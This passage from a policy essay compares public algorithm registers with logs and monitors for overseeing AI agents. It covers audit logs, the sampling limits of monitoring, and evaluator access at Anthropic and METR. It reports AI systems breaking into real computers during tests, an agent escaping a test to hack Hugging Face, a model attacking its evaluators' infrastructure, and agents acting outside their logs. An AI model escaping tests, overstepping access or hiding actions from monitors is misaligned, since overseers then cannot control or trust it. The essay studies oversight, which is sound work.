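Officials may also be unable to answer a good question in their own assessment. In the Dutch city that uses Avola to advise on welfare benefits, the fundamental-rights assessment included a question about how the city measured errors, but the city had no figure. De Troya and colleagues, who interviewed the staff, think the likely cause was a lack of expertise or resources. The assessment method is also meant to involve residents and civil society groups, but the city lacked the capacity to include them. These gaps matter even if the public never sees the document, because the city's aldermen rely on these assessments when they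 decide whether to approve a system. The aldermen, who answer to the city council, could have refused to approve Avola without an error rate.

Agencies report in the US federal inventory whether they have established training for the people who operate high-impact AI. They reported that they had in only 18.1% of entries, according to Das and colleagues, and the Department of Justice gave the same answer in all of its entries, that training was in progress. The question may have prompted the department to start training people, or staff may have given that answer only to complete the form. Another year's entries would help show which, if the form still includes the question.

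### Staff who work around the records

People who have to keep records sometimes change the records instead of their work. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They found these participants by screening 400 people with software experience on Prolific, a study recruitment website. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience in their role.

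Of the survey's 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those described the changes as positive. One respondent reported that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". These answers fit what Dutch officials told Nieuwenhuizen, but the survey covers record-keeping in general, and most of the respondents' organisations were probably private companies.

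Twenty-three respondents said that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. Some employees lacked the technical skills to keep the records properly. Others seem to have disliked being watched, and one respondent described an "Orwellian feeling". Forty-seven respondents said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

The survey contains less evidence of falsification than later citations suggest. Brandes summarises it as showing that some respondents described colleagues falsifying records. But Chappidi and colleagues list falsification among the things employees *may* do, and they don't report how many respondents had seen it. In their clearest example, a respondent said colleagues changed records in bulk around audits to meet performance targets, so the records may have been about staff rather than an algorithm.

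Only 11 respondents in the survey said that another organisation had ever queried or challenged their records. Public registers could lead to more questions, but officials can avoid scrutiny by writing vague entries. This is safer than lying because a vague entry breaks no rule and an audit can't catch them out. The 32 identical justifications from the US Department of Justice may be a better guide to how staff work around a public register than the altered records in the survey.

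### What stopped three Dutch systems

The best-known Dutch failures in automated decision-making involve welfare. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from several public bodies to select people to investigate for benefit fraud and other offences. Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate. Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to identify welfare applications that deserved a closer look.

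| Case | First evidence | Forum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | The law that authorised it, which was public | The District Court of The Hague | In February 2020 the court ruled that the law violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using SyRI |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | A 2021 report by the city's audit office | The city council and the city's executive | The city stopped using the model in 2021 |
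| Smart Check | The city's own tests, including a pilot in 2023 | The responsible alderman and the city council | The city abandoned it after the pilot |

A lawsuit ended SyRI. The government refused to disclose the risk model, even in court, and the judges held that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such an intrusion into people's lives. This secrecy helped the claimants. They didn't need to show how SyRI picked people, because the state had to justify the system and could not do so without revealing more. A brief register entry would probably not have changed the result, since the judges still could not have checked the model.

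The judgment also influenced later supervision. When the Dutch privacy watchdog took on monitoring algorithms in January 2023, its chairman cited the child benefit scandal and SyRI as examples of what could go wrong, according to DutchNews' *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog* (2023).

In Rotterdam, the audit office seems to have had the most influence. It warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it later that year. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED then used information requests to obtain the model and the data behind it. In 2023 they showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Their evidence was far more detailed than what the auditors had published, but the model was already out of use. The audit office later examined the city's algorithm register too, and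 in 2024 it concluded that it was unclear whom the register was meant to inform, as de Troya and colleagues report.

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because the city had measured errors in different groups and the alderman was willing to act on the results. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. In the 2023 pilot, which used real applications, the adjusted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Without the pilot, officials writing an honest register entry would have reported that the developers had corrected the bias. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published the full story in 2025.

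A register was not decisive in any of the three cases, but the cases are a poor test of whether one can be. The SyRI judgment came seven months before Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers, and Rotterdam stopped using its model more than a year before the national register began. Only Smart Check ended after the national register opened. Public anger about welfare algorithms is also part of why the Netherlands has a national register, so it makes little sense to blame the register for failing to expose them.

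Journalists and campaigners have had to do some of the searching that registers were supposed to make unnecessary. In February 2021 the broadcaster NOS and regional stations identified 25 municipalities that used algorithms to profile residents, according to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021). Some created risk profiles of people on social assistance, and others looked for residents who might need help with debts. Almost five years later, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom still relied on information requests to study the ten largest municipalities. The group's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) reports that their lists of algorithms were in poor shape and that the municipalities fell short of the GDPR in some respects.

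Bits of Freedom nevertheless wants to make registration mandatory. That is reasonable for a group that depends on information requests, because a request works much better when the writer knows which system to ask about. A complete register would save campaigners from having to find the systems themselves, though they would still have to request the documents that could serve as evidence.

### The US Homeland Security inventory in the news

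Reporters have made more use of the AI inventory that the US Department of Homeland Security published on 28 January 2026. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) took its headline from the inventory. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* found more than 200 uses in operation or development, almost 40% more than in July 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had added 24 of them, including tools for reviewing social media and processing tips. Journalists could hardly have compiled these totals from leaks.

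The most controversial entry was for Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, pointed out that the outlet 404 Media had reported on the app first. That story, based on leaked emails, came out in June 2025, about seven months before the inventory.

Unlike the leak, the inventory named the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of the facial recognition technology. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, this settled a question that had lingered since the first reports. With a supplier's name, reporters can look up its contracts, its results in independent accuracy tests and other customers' experiences. In this case, the register entry supported scrutiny that someone else had started.

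The department's next update, in July 2026, gave reporters a story that didn't depend on a leak. It changed the status of ICE's real-time translation tool from "pre-deployment" to deployed, but listed the tool as in use since June 2025, so the January inventory had been wrong. FedScoop quoted an expert who praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the safeguards, but objected that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before the department disclosed this in its public inventory.

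This is one of the clearest examples of a register creating scrutiny of its own. Anyone could see the problem by comparing two versions of an entry, without knowing how the tool worked. But the inventory became useful to critics only after the department corrected it. If the department had left the wrong status in place or entered a later date, reporters would have had no story. The news coverage also did not help people whose interviews had taken place during that year.

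The inventory may have contributed to a bigger change, the retirement of Hurricane Score, but the available evidence doesn't establish that it did. The score, listed as retired in the July update, estimated how likely people in a programme of alternatives to immigration detention were to abscond. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, says some of the characteristics it used raise significant concerns about equal protection. The public could read about some of these characteristics in the inventory, and the department later stopped using the score. However, the department may have replaced the tool for technical reasons or responded to pressure from elsewhere. Das and colleagues report the retirement without attributing it to the inventory. The inventory entry can't establish why the department stopped using the score, though an internal email or an official's testimony could.

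Asylum Text Analytics, another immigration tool, flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny and looks for patterns across the lawyers and others who prepare them. According to Lawfare, documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that the immigration service expanded the tool nationally before anyone had approved the privacy assessment that the law requires. An inventory would be unlikely to reveal this, because it can accurately list a tool and state that an assessment exists even if the agency expanded the tool before the assessment was approved. Applicants don't find out when the tool flags their case, so they would have little reason to request the documents themselves.

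### Enforcement under the Digital Services Act

In the EU, the obvious consequence for a platform would be a fine. The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. It found that X had misled users by selling its blue checkmark without properly verifying who was behind accounts, kept a deficient public repository of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data.

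None of these breaches concerned the implausible records that X files in the Transparency Database, although the Commission runs the database and researchers had already published the evidence.

The fine does show that the Commission will punish a platform for keeping a bad public record. An advertising repository is a kind of register where anyone should be able to see which advertisements a platform ran and who paid for them. The Commission found that X's repository left out important information, including the content of advertisements and the legal entity that paid for them, and that delays made it hard to use. An investigator can establish all of this by searching the repository.

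A false statement of reasons is harder to prove than a late one, because someone has to compare it with the platform's internal logs. Some faults in the Transparency Database can be challenged without those logs. The Commission can see X's long filing delays in its own database, for example, and could ask whether they meet the duty to file "without undue delay", even if every record were accurate.

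The proceedings against Meta rely on a different kind of evidence. The Commission opened two sets of proceedings in 2024, one on matters including deceptive advertising and elections, the other on the protection of children. Its preliminary findings of October 2025 covered Facebook's and Instagram's appeal processes, how users report illegal content, and how researchers get access to data. By trying to use an appeal form, a person can discover that it has no space for an explanation. The public records could not have revealed this, because they contain nothing about how an appeal works.

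The Commission did not base its announced findings on the Transparency Database in either case. Regulators seldom publish how they found a lead, so its staff may still have used the records to decide what to investigate. A platform can also settle DSA proceedings by offering binding commitments, in which case the Commission may not issue a decision that sets out the evidence in full. GFF's complaint to the Irish regulator about Facebook's explanations would be a better test of what the database can do, because it relies on public entries. If the regulator accepted those entries as evidence of a general practice, other organisations could build similar cases with little effort.

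### Looking for effects that leave no trace

The scarcity of cases in which a register led to a system being withdrawn is only weak evidence that registers don't deter anyone. Suppose a city wants to buy software that scores people for fraud risk, but an official persuades colleagues to drop the idea because the city would have to publish an entry and the press might criticise it. The register would have deterred the purchase, but there would be no entry, victim or newspaper story to show it. Known cases would therefore be scarce whether registers deterred officials this way or had no effect.

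Some made-up numbers help to show how little an observer should conclude. Say there is a 90% chance of seeing few such cases if registers deter officials, and a 95% chance if they don't. Someone who at first thought both possibilities equally likely should then put the chance of a deterrent effect at

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) = 0.49

The observer's estimate has fallen from 50% to 49%. The evidence counts more strongly against the claim that registers often provide the first proof of wrongdoing. Journalists and courts usually reveal their evidence, so such cases would leave traces.

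An official who fears publicity might still buy the software but leave it off the register or describe it so vaguely that nobody objects. Someone who looked only at the register would see fewer worrying systems and might conclude that it was working. Any serious test of deterrence therefore has to count systems from another source, such as purchasing records, council papers or an audit.

One approach would be to compare authorities that begin registering at different times. Researchers would count how many systems each group changed or withdrew, before and after the early group started:

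Effect = (early group after − early group before) − (late group after − late group before)

If withdrawals rose from 4 to 9 per 100 systems in the early group and from 4 to 6 in the late group, the estimated effect would be 3 per 100. Subtracting the late group's increase removes changes that affected both groups, such as a new law or a national scandal. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Cities that volunteer to register early probably care more about the issue and might have withdrawn more systems anyway, a problem that assigning the starting dates by lottery would solve.

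That comparison would still not separate the effect of writing an entry from the effect of publishing it. The officials in Nieuwenhuizen's study describe benefits from the writing, which a confidential form might provide just as well. Every authority could complete the form, and the ministry could test the effect of publication by publishing a random half of the entries at once and the rest a year later. Auditors who didn't know which entries were public would then check what had happened to the systems.

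The EU's future database of high-risk AI systems will also have both public and restricted entries. But a simple comparison of the two would show little about the effect of publicity, because police systems, whose entries are restricted, differ in many other ways from publicly listed systems such as recruitment tools.

A randomised test would need a lot of systems. If 5% of systems would change or end within a year without publication, and 10% with it, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

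n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

in each group, or about 860 in total. It would take more if authorities tended to treat all their systems alike. The Dutch register is large enough, but its records are already public, so researchers would need new entries, perhaps from several countries.

Small platforms are exempt from public filing, so researchers could post the same harmless but prohibited content on platforms just below and just above the size limit and compare the explanations they send. But the smaller platforms are also exempt from the rules on internal complaints and dispute bodies. If the larger platforms sent better explanations, those rules might be the reason, rather than the database.

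A country that makes registration compulsory will probably have to phase it in, because many authorities don't yet know which algorithms they use. Assigning the starting dates by lottery would add little to the cost and would let researchers measure the register's effect by comparing authorities that have published their entries with those that haven't. That comparison will no longer be possible once every authority has published.

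## What this implies for overseeing AI agents

An AI agent works on a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. The company that runs it usually keeps an action log, which records those actions in order, with their inputs and results. An action log can contain far more detail than a statement of reasons, but hardly anyone outside the company can read it. Governments and AI companies are now working out who should have access, and public registers have already faced some of the same problems.

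### One email in three logs

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an imaginary firm whose agent summarises the documents in one folder and emails them. Zhao and colleagues made up the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve every external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment.

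On 4 March the agent emails a document. The log entry for the email lists the agent's version, the user it works for, the tool it used, the recipient, the approval number and a hash of the attachment (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file changes). Two other systems record the same email.

| Log | Who writes it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent's own software | The agent sent the email at 10:02:14 and cited an approval |
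| Approval log | The server that issues approvals | The user approved this recipient and this attachment at 10:02:11 |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | The email went out at 10:02:15, and the gateway's own hash of the attachment matches |

The firm holds all three logs. An outside auditor gets the copies that the firm exports. The recipient gets only the email, and anyone named in the attachment gets nothing.

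Two days later the agent emails an attachment to a press address. This time the agent's log has no approval number, only a note that the user's account confirmed the email in the agent's chat window. The approval server has no matching record. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim that the agent followed the policy in March. The records can't show what the user understood or intended when confirming.

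An auditor can reach that verdict only because the claim is precise. Zhao and colleagues require a claim to name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The firm's own version, "a person approves every external email", gives no dates and doesn't define approval. A claim that an agent is "safe" doesn't meet these requirements, so it fails before anyone checks the logs.

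### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Suppose the auditor receives only the agent log, which the firm has signed and hash-chained. Each entry in a hash chain includes a hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the links that follow. The firm could still rebuild the whole chain, unless an outsider kept a copy of an earlier hash. The chain is intact and the log shows three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its software doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

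The auditor could not have found the fourth email by studying the agent log more closely, as two hypothetical versions of March show. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval, which its software leaves out of the log. The log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same answer in both. Saying that every email had approval would be wrong in the second version, and saying that one lacked approval would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can safely conclude only that the log is not enough to tell.

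Signatures do not help, because they protect only existing entries and the third email had no entry. Brandes uses this result to distinguish a record's fidelity from the properties that software can check.

One unapproved email can disprove the firm's claim, but the agent log can't prove it, however many good entries it contains. To prove the claim, the auditor needs a record that would show any violation and that the agent's side doesn't write, such as the gateway's. Whoever writes that record must also be accurate and beyond the control of the people under audit. In the example, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the approval server, which is probably good enough to catch a careless team, but not a firm whose managers want to hide something.

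Logs also lose entries by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one system's log lost 9.66% of its records without any warning when two processes wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. Other systems may do much better, but a company that runs many agents at once would have to test its logs for this problem before calling them complete.

A stricter design could prevent some of these losses. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) allows an action only after safely storing a record of it. This works only for actions that need the system's permission, so an agent that finds a way around the system leaves no record there.

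*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a second writer by having a separate process keep a log outside the agent's software. Zhao and colleagues report that a hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside log flagged all 28.

Giving examiners the second log hardly helped them, though. The rate at which they named the fault changed by two percentage points at most in the main runs, and in a further set one examiner did six points worse. Most of what they cited from the second log was the agent's own words, and the log was evidence only that the agent had produced those words, not that they were true. It therefore seems better to have software compare the two logs than to give both to a reader. The design also depends on the system's operator being honest, which an outside overseer can't assume.

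Many agent systems lack even the simpler protections. The researchers' earlier paper, *Auditable Agents* (2026), grades logs from level 0, where anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed, to level 3, where outsiders can verify signatures. Only two of the approaches it surveys offer any protection against tampering.

### One harmful action in a million

Even a complete log is useful only if someone can find the harmful actions in it. Random sampling, which worked well for questions about the Transparency Database, is a poor way to find such actions.

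If a share *p* of the actions in a log are harmful, the chance that one randomly chosen record is harmless is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* records in a sample are harmless is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of seeing at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a small share *p* of actions is harmful, a reader needs about 3/*p* random records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. If one action in a million is harmful, that is about 3 million records. A sample of 1,067 records, which was enough to estimate how many statements of reasons lack an explanation, would have about a 0.1% chance of including a harmful action.

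Seeing one harmful action is also a modest goal, because a sample that achieves it can still miss most of the others. At this rate, a log of 100 million actions would contain about 100 harmful ones, and a sample of 3 million would include about three of them.

The formula holds only if the reader recognises every harmful action they see. A reader who misses half of them needs about 6 million records for the same chance of detection. A harmful task can also consist of steps that each look harmless. An agent may open, compress and upload a file, and only someone who knows what the file contained and where it went would object. Reviewers can avoid this problem by sampling whole tasks, but each one takes much longer to read.

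If the agent's software never records the harmful actions, reviewers will find none of them in the log, however large a sample they check.

### What AI monitors find and miss

Companies therefore use software to choose what to review. The largest published example is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was investigating cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests, which an outside partner had built, were connected to the open internet because of a configuration error.

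In July 2026 Anthropic reported three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the gap before METR did, but having to prepare the material for an outsider evidently helped them find it.

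Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

Random sampling could not realistically have found the four incidents. If each incident took up a single transcript, a reader would have had to examine about 250 million different transcripts, more than half of the collection, for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

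However, the search found only the kind of problem its designers had in mind. An agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal network might leave no web address, so nobody would review the transcript. Finding the known incidents again is also a fairly easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

A better test would combine the two methods by drawing a random sample from the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan did not flag. If a sample of 3 million contained no harmful transcripts, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million of the unflagged transcripts were harmful. Up to about 470 harmful transcripts could still remain. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models, which may share its blind spots, so a different company's model would be a more convincing reviewer.

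The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, is similarly cautious about its own monitor's results. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified. It still presents the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

In AISI's most striking case, the test was accidentally impossible to pass. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert in AISI's systems. Like Zhao's mail gateway, the alert was a sign of the action that did not depend on the agent's log.

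Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can reveal why it acted. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how advances in AI could weaken oversight, including the monitoring of models in use. If written reasoning became less reliable, monitors would have to depend more on the actions themselves and would more often have to guess at their purpose. For example, the log entry for copying a customer database might look much the same whether the copy was a routine backup or a theft.

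### Identifiers, logs and legal duties

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, proposes activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that would show people when they were dealing with an agent. With an identifier, someone who received the press email could have found out that an agent sent it and which firm to ask about it.

Standards bodies are now drafting technical rules for this. A September 2026 draft on managing AI agents' identities lists seven fields that every audit record must have. Zhao and colleagues point out that these fields include the action the agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore comply with the draft but omit the one fact that made the press email a problem. Entries in the Transparency Database have a similar gap.

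Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. This requirement was postponed along with other high-risk rules, and applies to Annex III uses only from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, and companies don't have to publish their logs. The firm's email agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since that depends on what the agent is for.

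The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73), though this will matter little until the high-risk rules apply. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may never see the reports these regulators receive.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, including rules on incident reporting. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

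SB 53, California's AI safety law, didn't cover its first big case. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As enacted in 2025, the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into another company's computers usually causes neither.

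The gap was embarrassing enough that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

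The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made them in an accord signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could keep its promise to hire them by signing a contract on 31 December.

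The deadlines are also in an odd order, because auditors will arrive a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. In Zhao's terms, the companies will have named an auditor before naming the policy, the records or the rule for deciding.

### Four possible readers

Meijer argues that disclosure through registers needs somebody who can understand it. This applies even more to action logs. The table compares the people who might read these logs.

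| Reader | What this reader could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including journalists | Compare companies and notice patterns that insiders didn't look for | The logs are full of confidential material |
| An affected person | Recognise a false entry, and show what harm the action did | Often has no idea that an agent was involved |
| A regulator | Demand the logs and punish a company that withholds them | Needs technical staff, and may hear only about incidents above a legal threshold |
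| An independent evaluator | Examine the evidence closely and question the company's staff | Usually needs the company's permission |

An example from October 2026 shows how much the choice of reader matters. METR had examined Anthropic's case that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors the internal use of its models. But METR worked from the internal version, which also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

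These examples led METR to conclude in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. It judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A member of the public who read only the published version could reasonably have been more confident than METR.

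The gap resembles the one between the Dutch register's entry for the Avola welfare software and the assessment behind it. In both cases, the public could read a description of the safeguards but not the document containing the evidence of how well they worked.

METR's position was not strong, however. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, without altering any conclusions. The reviewers also describe their work as relatively lightweight. They saw the internal report but did not examine the company's logs for themselves.

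METR's researchers soon had much closer access to Anthropic's internal systems, the same kind that employees have, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. In November METR published a second study, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public learned less about the evidence than it had from the first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster.

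This may be a good reason, but readers can't judge it. They have only METR's conclusions and a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers at least know that something is missing, which they often don't know when a register's form has no field for the information.

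### Where the comparison with registers breaks down

A registered system usually does one thing. Amsterdam's scan cars check parking, so one entry can describe what the system does and which mistakes to expect. An AI agent may write a report in the morning and delete files in the afternoon without any change to its model or instructions. A system-level record could list the agent's tools and permissions, but in Zhao's example the list of tools would show only that the agent *could* email any address, not what it sent.

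Decision-level records don't carry over easily to AI agents either. Platforms take only a few kinds of measures, such as removing a post or suspending an account, so the Commission could design a form for them. Even then, the catch-all category became the most common. A form for agent actions would have to cover everything that people do on a computer, and companies would probably file many of those actions under "other".

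People harmed by agents also tend to learn of the harm by luck. A platform must notify the user whose post it removes, but nobody has to notify the person whose name was in the email to the press. After the security incidents, Anthropic notified the owners of the systems Claude had entered, but it could do so only because its own scans had found the transcripts.

Agent logs can also be more sensitive than moderated posts. The Transparency Database leaves out the posts themselves, even though most were visible to other users at some point. An agent's log may contain medical letters, source code or instructions for breaking into a particular computer.

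The comparison is stronger for the people who write the records. City officials, platforms and AI developers all describe their own conduct, and all have reasons to be vague about it.

### The case for public action records

The best argument for publishing records of what AI agents do is that nobody needs permission to read them. Researchers in Pisa could show that X's records were implausible because anyone could download the database. X did not choose the researchers, and it could not redact their paper or withdraw their access to the data. By contrast, a company that hires its own auditor can look for a more agreeable one the next year.

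Public records also allow comparisons between companies. Without them, an evaluator at one developer might find that its agents evade their controls twice a month but not know whether this is unusual. And the public may ask questions that would not occur to a safety researcher, such as how often agents contact journalists or apply for jobs in someone else's name.

The main objection is confidentiality, and removing the confidential parts would spoil many of the records. A public entry for the press email might state that on 6 March an agent sent one external message with an attachment, after a user confirmed it. The entry would be true and might fill every required field, but without the recipient and the content, no reader could tell that anything had gone wrong. The TikTok entries have the same weakness.

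Publishing a hash of the attachment would help a little, because anyone who already had the file could confirm that it was the one the agent sent. No one else could learn the file's contents from the hash. The volume of records would also be a problem, though AI models could do much of the reading. Completeness is a harder problem, because if a company publishes its agent's own log, the public cannot confirm from the log alone that nothing is missing.

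A narrower scheme might avoid some of this. Companies could publish only a few kinds of consequential action, such as an agent entering someone else's computer system, together with the agent's identifier. The system's owner has its own logs and could check whether the company had published the action. This would turn potential victims into second writers, in Zhao's sense. They would first have to notice the agent, and companies might need to delay publication by some weeks so that the entries didn't reveal security holes.

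It would also need a regulator to define the categories, so that companies don't decide for themselves whether the disclosure rule covers them, as they do under New York's hiring law.

### The case for restricted logs

The alternative is to keep the logs private, give regulators or evaluators access to them, and publish incident reports and the results of outside tests. Its supporters can point to METR's review, where an expert learned more from a few withheld examples than from a long public description. An evaluator can read confidential material without spreading it and can question the staff who wrote it.

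Outside testers can also publish their own findings. Anthropic's three incidents became public because Anthropic reported them on 30 July 2026. Five days later, AISI reported another from its own testing. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The public did not have to rely on the developer's account of that incident.

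The most serious objection concerns independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, but Anthropic can withdraw its invitation to evaluators, and a bank has no such power over its supervisors.

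METR's published work suggests that this objection casts more doubt on METR's authority than on its honesty. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would probably not have called its evidence "far from adequate" or told readers that most of the best evidence was missing. But in Bovens's terms, METR can question and judge, while any consequences depend on someone else.

Scale is a further difficulty. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents inside AI companies, covered one month, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Continuously supervising four companies, each with hundreds of millions of transcripts, would take far more people or a great deal of trust in AI monitors.

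Incident reports also have a weak point, the threshold for filing them. If they are due only after death or injury, the public will not hear about near misses whose lessons could prevent such harm. But requiring one after every odd action would make reports pile up like statements of reasons. A rule based on what the agent did would probably work better than one based on the damage. For example, a rule covering any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, however little harm it caused.

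A law could deal with some of the objections by giving evaluators access that companies cannot withdraw and the right to publish their conclusions. A court or regulator could then review redactions, much as the EU's Court of Justice requires when a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining a credit decision. The law could also require a second log that the agent's developer does not control.

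Evaluators could also test a company's monitoring without reading millions of records. They could plant harmful actions among an agent's ordinary ones, without telling the monitoring team, and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch all 59 of 59 planted actions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of actions like these, because monitors that missed 5% would catch all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05).

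Evaluators can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of, and a capable agent might recognise a test and behave differently in it. However, planted actions would produce an error rate measured by someone other than the operator, which neither the Avola assessment nor most register entries contain.
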